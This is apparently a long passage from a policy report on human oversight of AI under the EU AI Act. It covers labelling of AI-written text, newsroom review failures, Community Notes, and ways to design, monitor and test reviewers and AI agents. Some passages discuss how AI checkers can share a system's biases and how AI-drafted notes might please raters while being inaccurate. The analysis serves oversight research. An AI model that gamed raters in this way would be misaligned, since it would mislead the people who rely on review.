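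| Articles on EU policy that a website posts without review | Yes |
| Articles that a second AI system edited and a person checked only for grammar | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change that nobody competent reviewed | Yes |

Two AI systems and a person have handled the articles edited by a second AI system, which may read very well, but nobody has checked whether they are true. A reviewer who reads only the finished translation can confirm that it is fluent but not that it matches the original. The safety warning was reviewed if the official compared its place, time and advice with the forecast before approving it, but not if they approved it without checking. The public would see the same warning either way.

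The guidelines don't require anyone other than the person who prompted the AI to review the text. A climate scientist could apparently generate a book, check it carefully and publish it without a label. That is reasonable insofar as the scientist knows the subject, but authors are poor at spotting their own mistakes, and someone who chose what the AI should argue has less reason to doubt the result.

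The exception no longer applies if AI substantively changes the text after sign-off. Suppose an editor approves an article reporting that a council may close two libraries, and the newspaper's app then uses AI to shorten it to "Council to close two libraries". Readers get a false claim that the editor never checked, so the newspaper has to review the new version or label it. This is a good rule because it applies to the text people actually read, but a newsroom can only follow it if it knows everywhere that software rewrites its articles.

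The European Commission's guidelines name fact-checking as the minimum for human review but do not mention checking for bias against groups. If AI-written crime reports mentioned a suspect's nationality only when the suspect was foreign, each report would pass a fact-check, just like the slanted CV summaries, and the guidelines contain no instruction for editors to look for the pattern.

### What the code of practice adds

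Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which came out in June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, and that those that don't sign can expect closer scrutiny and will have to justify their own measures.

Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can use the exception by applying their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a company that publishes sustainability reports, need a policy for review before publication. The policy must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and steps that ensure the review happens. These signatories must also publish contact details, but they do not have to record the review of each text.

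One definition in the code is badly drafted. Under it, signatories must label text only if no person has checked it and nobody holds editorial responsibility for it. Taken literally, this would let a company avoid the label by accepting responsibility for articles that nobody had read. The Act doesn't allow this. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that the exception applies only if a person has checked the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

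The code's first draft had stricter record-keeping rules. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, it would have required organisations relying on the exception to keep logs identifying the reviewer and the date of approval. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called this a direct interference with editorial freedom and warned that it could lead to indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. They wanted the law to presume that media with legal responsibility for what they publish also exercise editorial control.

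They got most of what they wanted. Their worry about press freedom is serious, since a government hostile to a newspaper could demand approval records to find out who had handled a story. But without records, an authority investigating a complaint has little evidence except the publisher's word. A log can't prove that an editor read an article closely, but it can sometimes prove that the editor didn't, for example if the same person approved 60 articles in an hour.

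Other critics find the standard too vague. *Transparency as an Obligation* (Journalism Funders Forum, 2026) quotes Krisztina Rozgonyi, a media policy researcher, who thinks that regular professional editing will qualify and that smaller outlets may now have to put their editorial policies in writing. It is still unclear whether a quick glance would qualify if that is a newsroom's regular practice for weather reports or match results. The European Commission says that cursory approval is not enough, but also that its definition leaves existing media procedures unaffected, so a publisher and a regulator could each quote the guidelines to support opposite positions.

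### Trading a label for a check

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complains that a wholly AI-written article can appear without a label if a named person signs it off. This understates what the guidelines require, since a signature without a real review doesn't count. But it fairly describes what readers will see, which is the same unlabelled page whether the editor spent an hour or ten seconds on the article.

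The exchange can still benefit readers, because an editor can correct errors that a label would leave in place, such as a wrong polling date. Whether readers gain depends on how many errors the check removes, and a large audit of American newspapers gives some idea of how effective it would have to be.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Of the articles it labelled AI-generated, 41% contained invented claims. That is 8.2 times the rate for articles it labelled human-written, which implies a rate of about 5% for the latter.

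Under the exception, a reviewed AI article needs no label, just like a human-written one. To cut the share of articles with invented claims from 41% to 5%, editors would have to fix 88% of the articles that contain them. If editors did only as well as the doctors who caught a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, 27% of the unlabelled articles would still contain an invented claim.

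This calculation is rough. Some of the AI-written articles had probably been edited already, in which case the original error rate was higher than 41%. The two groups of articles also came from different kinds of newspapers and covered different topics. The audit also relies on Pangram, a detector that some of the researchers help to make. But false alarms can't explain the main result. An outside test found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human-written texts. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 150 articles here, and it flagged some 17,000.

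AI use was most common where human review is likely to be weakest. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% in larger ones. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from prominent guests, and editors may hesitate to ask them which sentences they wrote themselves.

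Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different outlet, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. American publishers had no duty like the one in Article 50(4), so this result reflects voluntary disclosure. They also had a reason not to disclose, since 56% of Americans in a Pew survey that the researchers cite said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

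### When editors let errors through

A newsroom can review AI-written articles and still publish many errors. From late 2022, the American technology site CNET ran 77 articles, mostly on personal finance, that an AI system had drafted. Human editors checked them, knowing that AI had written the drafts. After other journalists found mistakes, CNET reviewed all 77 articles and in January 2023 reported corrections to 41. One article gave the yearly earnings on $10,000 in an account paying 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. Many of the other corrections were small.

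In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist but were attributed to real authors. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list and had not checked it. The list was in a supplement from an outside company, and the newspaper's editors had not reviewed it. Searching for a few of the titles would have revealed the problem in minutes.

It's unclear who would have had to label that list under EU rules. The European Commission says that a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it doesn't control whether and how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that buys a finished supplement might have no duty to label it, and the duty would then fall on the supplier.

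### What outsiders can find out

A reader can't tell from an unlabelled article whether a review took place. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), a plan for a study of how newsrooms apply Article 50(4), lists the possible reasons for a missing label: a person wrote the article, it falls outside the rule, or the exception applies. Because compliance depends on what happens inside the newsroom, the researchers will report editors' answers as the editors' own account and will not accuse any outlet of breaking the law.

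Readers may struggle to find out who is responsible for a text. The Media and Journalism Research Center reads the law as not requiring an outlet to name its responsible editor publicly, but the European Commission says the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. Publishing these details takes little effort and gives readers somewhere to send corrections.

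Larger media companies may also claim the exception from labelling for all their AI-generated text at once. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act gives recognised media some protection when big platforms moderate content. Under it, a media company declares to the platform that it subjects AI-generated content to human review or editorial control. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that this declaration in effect claims the exception. But the exception depends on what happened to each text, which a declaration about the company's general practice does not establish.

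Anyone can complain to the national authority. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A local news site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules.

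Readers need labels because most of them can't recognise AI-written text themselves. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to tell human-written from AI-written personal profiles, such as those on dating and job sites. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. They took contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a language model can easily produce both.

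Practice with AI writing tools makes people much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), five people who often use AI for their own writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. An editor with that skill could catch a freelancer's undeclared AI draft, but would still have to check its facts.

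Hidden watermarks also can't show whether an editor checked a text, which is what the exception depends on. Article 50(2) requires AI providers to mark output in a form that software can detect. Stan describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began doing this for text on 2 August. Its method slightly changes the model's choice of words to form a pattern that only a detector with the right key can find. The mark also appears when someone asks Claude to proofread or translate their own writing, so detecting it shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Heavy paraphrasing can remove the mark.

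### What labels do to belief

The label is a capitalised "AI" near the headline, optionally with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests that the European Commission describes in the code, people noticed and understood the label better when it included the extra word. The Commission also states that the label is meant to show a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had written the labeled headlines without a person's help. A publisher that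 labels a carefully checked article can therefore lose some of the trust it deserves. This gives honest publishers a good reason to use the labeling exception for human-reviewed text, but it also gives careless publishers a reason to abuse it.

Labels may do even less to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. The arguments moved readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the argument made no significant difference, although nearly all of them believed the label. A good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it, so this isn't necessarily a failure of labeling, but it does make a label a poor substitute for removing false claims from the text.

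Labelling some texts as AI-written could also affect how people read unlabelled ones. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning. AI labels might work the same way. If readers are used to seeing "AI" above the weather report, they may assume that a person wrote the unlabelled article below it, even though AI may have written it and an editor only reviewed it.

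### Notes added after publication

Many false posts appear on social media without an editor reviewing them. The AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a platform that only hosts their posts has no duty to label them. Several platforms now rely on their users to add corrections. The best-studied system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

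A simple majority vote would let the larger camp decide, so X fits a statistical model to the ratings:

rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Raters score a note 1 if they find it helpful and 0 if they don't. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and raters aren't asked about their politics. Under the rules X published, a note appears once its helpfulness reaches about 0.4.

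Suppose there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. If everyone in the first camp rates a note 1 and everyone in the second rates it 0, the model attributes the whole difference to viewpoint. The note's helpfulness is 0, even if the first camp supplied 90 of the 100 ratings. If 95% of each camp rate a note as helpful, its helpfulness is 0.45 and it appears. (The real model also shrinks its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

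The method guards against one-sided notes, but it is slow and publishes few of them. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very late notes can raise this average, but even a day is long for a post that spreads within hours. A false claim on which the two camps are firmly divided may never get a public note.

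Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts and estimated that a community note cut later reposts by 46%, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note appeared.

AI can shorten the first step by drafting a note within minutes of a post, and it can cover posts that no volunteer would bother with. In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI systems propose notes, while people's ratings still decide which ones appear. But the ratings then become the bottleneck. X's rules required at least five ratings before a note could qualify. If volunteers give 100,000 ratings a day, 10,000 proposed notes get ten each on average, but 50,000 get only two each.

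The raters also have the same task as an editor with an AI draft. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), researchers including members of X's team warned that AI systems could learn to write notes that raters find helpful but that are inaccurate. Agreement between opposing camps protects against political bias in a note, but it protects less against an invented statistic, because people on both sides can find a fluent note convincing if none of them opens the source.

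## Designs that help reviewers catch more errors

An organisation can change what its reviewers see, when they see it and how many cases they must review. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and how reliable it is. Researchers have often tested these remedies on students or online volunteers, so the results are a better guide to what might work than to how well it would work in a personnel department.

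### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

To prevent anchoring, an employer can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated the defendants, and its last rating contradicted the statements. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

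Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it. At that point, 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the AI was wrong three times. After seeing its ratings, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others got all three of those cases right.

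Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment accepted the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 chose "medium", halfway between the rating the statements supported and the AI's. A recruiter might similarly move an underrated woman from 40th place to 20th when she belongs in the top ten. The log would record an override even though she still wouldn't get an interview.

Judging first therefore helps only if the first judgement affects the final decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and somebody else should settle any disagreement. This loses much of the time the AI would save, because the recruiter has to assess every applicant unaided. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a more limited use in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),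 where an organisation can ask for a prior judgement on tasks that aren't urgent to detect automation bias. An employer could do this for one applicant in ten and measure how much the tool changes its recruiters' first opinions.

### Prompts that interrupt a quick approval

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a habitual judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, or a rule that a doctor must first consider an alternative. In a hiring tool, the "approve" button might stay inactive until the recruiter writes down one reason the ranking could be wrong.

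In Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a plate of food. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and those who benefited most were high in "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing prompts did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

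So the prompts may help least the reviewers who need them most. They also add 50 minutes of work a day if a reviewer spends fifteen seconds on each of 200 approvals, and a tired recruiter may type the same sentence every time. Still, asking reviewers to justify approvals is better than the approach in Polish job centres, where counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not keeping it.

### Explanations and links to the source

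Explanations have a mixed record of helping reviewers, although a reviewer who knows why the tool ranked someone low should be able to judge whether the reason is a good one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they came as bare labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. Tutors generally resisted them better than lay participants did, but the difference was not significant when the AI gave only written reasoning. Gaube and colleagues cite a personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues (2024), in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, as noted in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

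The effort of checking seems to explain much of this. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the problem. A paragraph on why the tool rated an applicant's leadership poorly doesn't make checking easier, because the recruiter has more to read and nothing to check it against.

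Links from each statement to its source can make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes links that encourage users to verify each assertion and trace its origin. If every sentence in a CV summary linked to the CV line it was based on, a recruiter could check most sentences in seconds. An invented employment gap would have no line to link to, so the missing link would warn the recruiter. A link to a real line that doesn't support the sentence would be more dangerous, because a recruiter who sees that a source exists may not open it.

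Links don't show the recruiter what the summary left out. The interface could do this by displaying the full CV and shading the parts the summary used. Neither links nor shading would help with the biased ranking, since no line in the CV explains why a woman ranks below an equally qualified man.

### Error rates and confidence scores

Reviewers can adjust their suspicion if they know how often a system is wrong, and how this is worded may matter. In the first experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue images for a fictitious disease. An AI advised them on 60 of the images. It was right about 50 and consistently wrong about the other ten, which were all of one type. Students who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong copied this mistake less often than students who had read nothing about its accuracy, though the difference was clear only in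 the second half of the assisted images. Students who had read the equivalent statement that 80% of the advice was correct did not do significantly better than the uninformed group.

The uninformed students had followed the AI's wrong advice even though they later estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%. In the third experiment, even people who had read a warning made more errors with the AI than others made without it.

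Many officials who use risk ratings aren't told how often people rated as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The rating can still be useful, because a group can be riskier than average even if most of its members never reoffend. But the system didn't display the 18% figure, and an official who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" will treat many prisoners too harshly.

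A confidence score gives the same kind of information for a single output. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of housing estimates in which such scores helped people match their trust to the system's reliability. They are useful for catching errors caused by poor input, such as a blurred scan. But a biased hiring tool can assign the same confidence to its unfairly low ratings of women as to its accurate ratings, so a recruiter who checked only low-confidence ratings would miss the biased ones.

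### Planted faults with feedback

When real faults are rare, reviewers stop expecting them. X-ray security screening counters this with Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends as a model. The software inserts fake threats into the scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 CV summaries contain a fault. For the recruiter with a *d′* of 1.8, the threshold that minimises total errors would catch only 5% of faults. If the employer adds 42 faulty summaries, about 5% of the summaries the recruiter sees are faulty. A recruiter who adjusts the threshold to that rate will catch 23% of both planted and real faults. On average, the recruiter will catch about 2.3 of the ten real faults instead of 0.5, but will wrongly reject about five more sound summaries. Adding the planted faults is therefore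 worthwhile if a missed fault does at least roughly three times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

Feedback could achieve more, because a recruiter who learns what the faults look like would become better at detecting them as well as more suspicious. Planted cases also let the employer measure how often recruiters catch faults, which it can rarely do with real cases. The employer could also test the review itself for bias by planting cases of an underrated woman and an equally qualified, equally underrated man, then comparing how often recruiters move each of them up.

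The employer has to vary the faults, or recruiters will learn to spot only one kind. It must also remove the fictitious applicants before they take a place on a real shortlist.

### A second reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor also discusses the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks critical decisions. The two reviewers can work in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first one's decision. They can also work in parallel without knowing what the other decided, which keeps them from anchoring on each other's answers.

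Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two recruiters each miss 30% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound outputs, and their mistakes are independent. If either can reject an output, only 9% of faults get through, but wrongful rejections rise to 19% because a sound output has to pass both recruiters. If both must agree to reject, wrongful rejections fall to 1%, but 51% of faults get through. The table gives the results for 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty. In the last column, a missed fault counts as much as 20 wrongful rejections.

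| Who can reject an output | Faults caught | Sound outputs wrongly rejected | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 35 | 95 | 110 | 395 |
| Either of two | 46 | 181 | 185 | 270 |
| Only both together | 25 | 10 | 35 | 520 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, requiring agreement is by far the best rule and the only one here that results in fewer than the 50 errors that would occur without review. If a missed fault is much worse, either reviewer should be able to reject alone. An employer could therefore let either recruiter delete a doubtful sentence from a summary but require both to agree before removing someone from the shortlist.

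The agreement rule also gives the second recruiter less to read, because they need to read only the 130 outputs that the first recruiter rejected. Under the other rule, they have to read the 870 that the first one approved.

In practice, reviewers' errors are rarely independent. Suppose 20% of the faults cannot be detected from the summary alone, and neither recruiter opens the CV. If each still misses 30% of faults overall, together they miss about 21%, rather than the 9% they would miss if their errors were independent. Giving the second recruiter the CV without the summary would catch more faults than adding a third recruiter who reads the same summary.

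Adding a second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. Parallel review reduces this risk if each recruiter has to record a judgement under their own name.

### Monitoring outcomes and overrides by group

In Gaube and colleagues' example, applicants record video answers to interview questions, one program transcribes them, and another scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcript worse, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and that can lower the score.

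Three people share the oversight. A hiring manager gets a warning about poor sound or frequent transcription errors and can ignore that applicant's score. A technician tracks different groups' scores over time and can stop the scoring program. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem concerns fairness and can also stop the program. All three must report problems to one another.

For the tool that ranks CVs, an employer would need at least the following figures for each group:

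- how often the tool shortlists its members;
- how often recruiters overturn the tool in each direction;
- how often members are on the final shortlist;
- how many qualified people are among those the recruiters left rejected.

The last figure takes the most work, but the override log can mislead without it. In the earlier example, where the log made the tool look slightly harsher on men, 140 qualified women and 30 qualified men were still among the rejected. Suppose the tool also rightly rejected 1,000 women and 1,000 men. If a panel rechecks 100 of the rejected women and 100 of the rejected men, it will find about 12 qualified women and 3 qualified men.

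Comparing men and women needs no special permission, but comparing ethnic groups, for example, depends on Article 4a of the amended AI Act, which allows the use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that this rule assumes someone briefly brings in sensitive data, measures the bias and then removes the data. That process suits a test before launch much better than years of monthly monitoring. An employer might run separate, limited checks and keep only the totals for each group, but it would need legal advice on whether each check was strictly necessary.

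### Workload, training and the authority to say no

These designs help only if employers use them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is weak on this point, because providers must specify oversight measures but the deployer's general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex measures. That may be too pessimistic, since the instructions must describe the oversight measures, but an employer that wants to do little could still argue that it doesn't have to carry out the complex ones.

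Even reviewers with every formal power can fail to catch errors when they have to meet output targets. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, management put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. More training or a better interface would have done little to fix this.

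Air traffic control supervisors manage workload during the shift, according to Gaube and colleagues. They monitor how busy each sector of airspace is, and can split a busy sector between controllers or merge quiet ones. An employer could similarly limit each recruiter's queue and hold back further AI outputs until someone has time to read them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and practice in responding to them. It cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. Reviewers should also know whether false alarms or missed cases are worse in their job. A bank may worry more about blocking honest customers' payments, while a clinic may worry more about missing tumours. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk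 of severe partner violence, and in some cases followed its recommendations uncritically.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without damaging their careers, but a common arrangement discourages disagreement. In Catalonia, an official who changes a RisCanvi rating must have another person validate the change, while accepting the rating requires no second check. This rule may prevent arbitrary decisions, but it also makes it quicker to agree. An organisation could remove the imbalance by having the second person also check a random selection of accepted ratings.

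Laux (2023), as summarised by the European Data Protection Supervisor, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be incompetent, biased or self-interested. He takes this "institutionalised distrust" from democratic theory, in which elections and courts exist because nobody should have to rely on a ruler's good character. His six principles include a duty to justify using the system at all, limited terms or rotation for overseers, and decisions by several people instead of one.

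Rotating overseers makes it harder for them to grow too close to the provider or the employer, but it also removes people just as they have learned how a particular tool fails. Rotation therefore suits auditors and review panels better than the recruiters who check outputs every day. Collective decisions also have a limit, because several people who depend on the same employer may all hesitate to delay a profitable product.

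### Reviewing 10,000 outputs a day

Suppose a recruitment platform's tool produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take 500 hours, a full working day for about 63 people. Few organisations would pay for that, and many would no longer have a reason to buy the tool.

Sampling and alerts are the usual alternatives. The table assumes that 5% of outputs are faulty and that reviewers catch 70% of the faults they see and wrongly reject 10% of sound outputs. The alerts flag 1,000 outputs, including 300 of the 500 faults.

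| What reviewers check | Hours | Faults caught | Sound outputs wrongly rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Everything | 500 | 350 | 950 | 1,100 |
| 200 outputs at random | 10 | 7 | 19 | 512 |
| 1,000 flagged outputs | 50 | 210 | 70 | 360 |

Alerts work best here because 30% of the outputs they flag for reviewers are faulty. At that rate, the same reviewers are right in three quarters of their overrides, compared with about a quarter when they read every output. Alerts also save time because reviewers have fewer outputs to read.

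A random sample catches very few errors, but it can measure how well the system works. If the true error rate were 5%, a careful panel checking 200 outputs would usually estimate it at between 2% and 8%. Small groups need extra attention, because a minority making up 5% of applicants would supply only about ten of those 200 cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that sampling often happens after a decision has taken effect and does not protect people outside the sample. It recommends representative samples and closer scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases.

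Alerts also miss faults, 200 of them in the example, and reviewers who have learned to rely on alerts will have little reason to look for these. The two methods work better together, with alerts used to find faults and a small random sample of unflagged outputs used to find out what the alerts miss.

An AI tool could also check all 10,000 outputs without tiring, comparing every summary with its CV. But it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. For example, a language model that undervalues women's careers may not flag a ranking that does the same. Suppose a checker normally misses 20% of faults, or 100 of the 500. If 300 of the faults come from associations that both systems learned from similar training text, the checker may miss all 300 and a fifth of the other 200, or 340 in total.

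A checker that works differently is safer. An ordinary program that compares the dates in a summary with those in the CV could catch many invented employment gaps without judging the candidate's career. Omissions remain difficult to catch, since the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when a fact was missing.

### Agents that act in many steps

The reviewers described so far accept or reject an output, but an AI agent pursues a goal through a long series of actions. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, write to them, answer their questions, arrange interviews and drop those who don't reply. If it takes 400 steps to fill a vacancy and a recruiter spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take more than three hours. If the recruiter skips the approvals and each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the first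 100 steps is 63%.

Even a recruiter with time to check every step could miss a problem that only shows across many decisions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The research leader would never have agreed to this pattern, but by the time it appears in a weekly summary, the students have already gone without help.

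Article 14 fits AI agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues object that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is hard when the agent meets new situations. Undoing the agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and a recruiter can't unsend a rejection that led an applicant to accept another job. Gaube and colleagues likewise think real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact.

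Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human work to the time before the agent starts. The person responsible writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the recruitment agent, it might look like this:

- purposes: find suitable candidates for the vacancy, with quality ahead of speed;
- limits: never reject anyone without a recruiter's approval, and never search private social media;
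- considerations: allow for illness, disability and caring duties when a candidate replies late;
- triggers for handing over: a candidate asks for an adjustment, the agent is unsure, or women start dropping out much more often than men.

Software then has to enforce the agenda, for instance by blocking the agent from using the function that sends rejections. Afterwards, the person reviews the agent's actions, looks for patterns that nobody foresaw and revises the agenda before the next vacancy. Baum and colleagues intend this to complement intervention during use, because the triggers determine when a person has to step in. They argue that it can count as oversight under Article 14.

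The proposal is a philosophical argument, and its practical value will depend on how well people write such agendas and how reliably agents follow them. A firm limit such as the approval rule is the most dependable part, because access controls can enforce it regardless of the agent's reasoning. An instruction such as "Allow for caring duties" leaves much more to the agent's interpretation. The triggers have the same weakness as the automatic shutdown, because someone has to think of them beforehand. Revising the agenda after each vacancy will gradually fill the gaps, but the candidates whose cases revealed them will already have lost their chance at the job.

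## Testing oversight, enforcing it and deciding who answers for failures

An employer can adopt all of these designs and still not know whether its recruiters catch faults. To find out, it can use a checklist or run an experiment with real reviewers, but the two methods can produce opposite results for the same workplace.

### Checklists and experiments

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that an organisation has taken certain steps. Langer and colleagues suggest items based on Article 14, such as whether the reviewer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, whether the reviewer has been trained in the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick off all of these for the hiring tool in a morning, but that would show only that a recruiter is able to intervene. The Polish job centres would have passed an item on whether counsellors could change a profile,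 yet counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles.

Adding items doesn't solve this. An auditor could also ask about reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could be extended indefinitely.

In an experiment, reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers record which faulty outputs they catch and whether their overrides are right. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires specialists in studies with human participants, and the result may not hold in another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat it whenever the provider updates the system or the employer changes its staff.

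Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment if the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the most worrying case, an oversight arrangement that passes the checklist but fails in practice. It seems better to use the checklist to reject obviously inadequate arrangements and to run at least a small experiment on those that pass.

At least one detailed proposal for checking compliance would assess human oversight only by examining procedures and documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible checks into "controls", which examine procedures and documents, and "tests", which measure how a system behaves. It includes tests for robustness, such as extreme loads and simulated attacks, but its seven checks for human oversight, among them a manual override and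 tamper-evident logs, are all controls. None of the seven concerns automation bias.

### A test for the hiring tool

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool tests oversight before selling the tool. It hires ten recruiters from companies like its customers and divides 4,000 outputs among them, half about women and half about men. It plants 100 faults in each half, some of them invented employment gaps and others unfairly low ranks. The recruiters work at their normal pace of three minutes per output, so the test takes 200 hours in total, or two and a half days per recruiter.

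The planted faults make up 5% of the outputs, the same share as in normal use. A higher share would make the test cheaper, but it would also make the recruiters more suspicious than they are at work.

Before the test, the provider writes down what counts as a pass, because otherwise it could defend almost any result. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify any form of oversight as the best possible one. If a missed fault and a wrongful rejection are equally bad, then under the break-even rule the hit rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. The provider also requires a hit rate of at least 60%.

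These are invented results:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 52% | 74% | 63% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Hit rate divided by false-alarm rate | 13 | 37 | 21 |
| Errors without review | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors after review | 124 | 64 | 188 |

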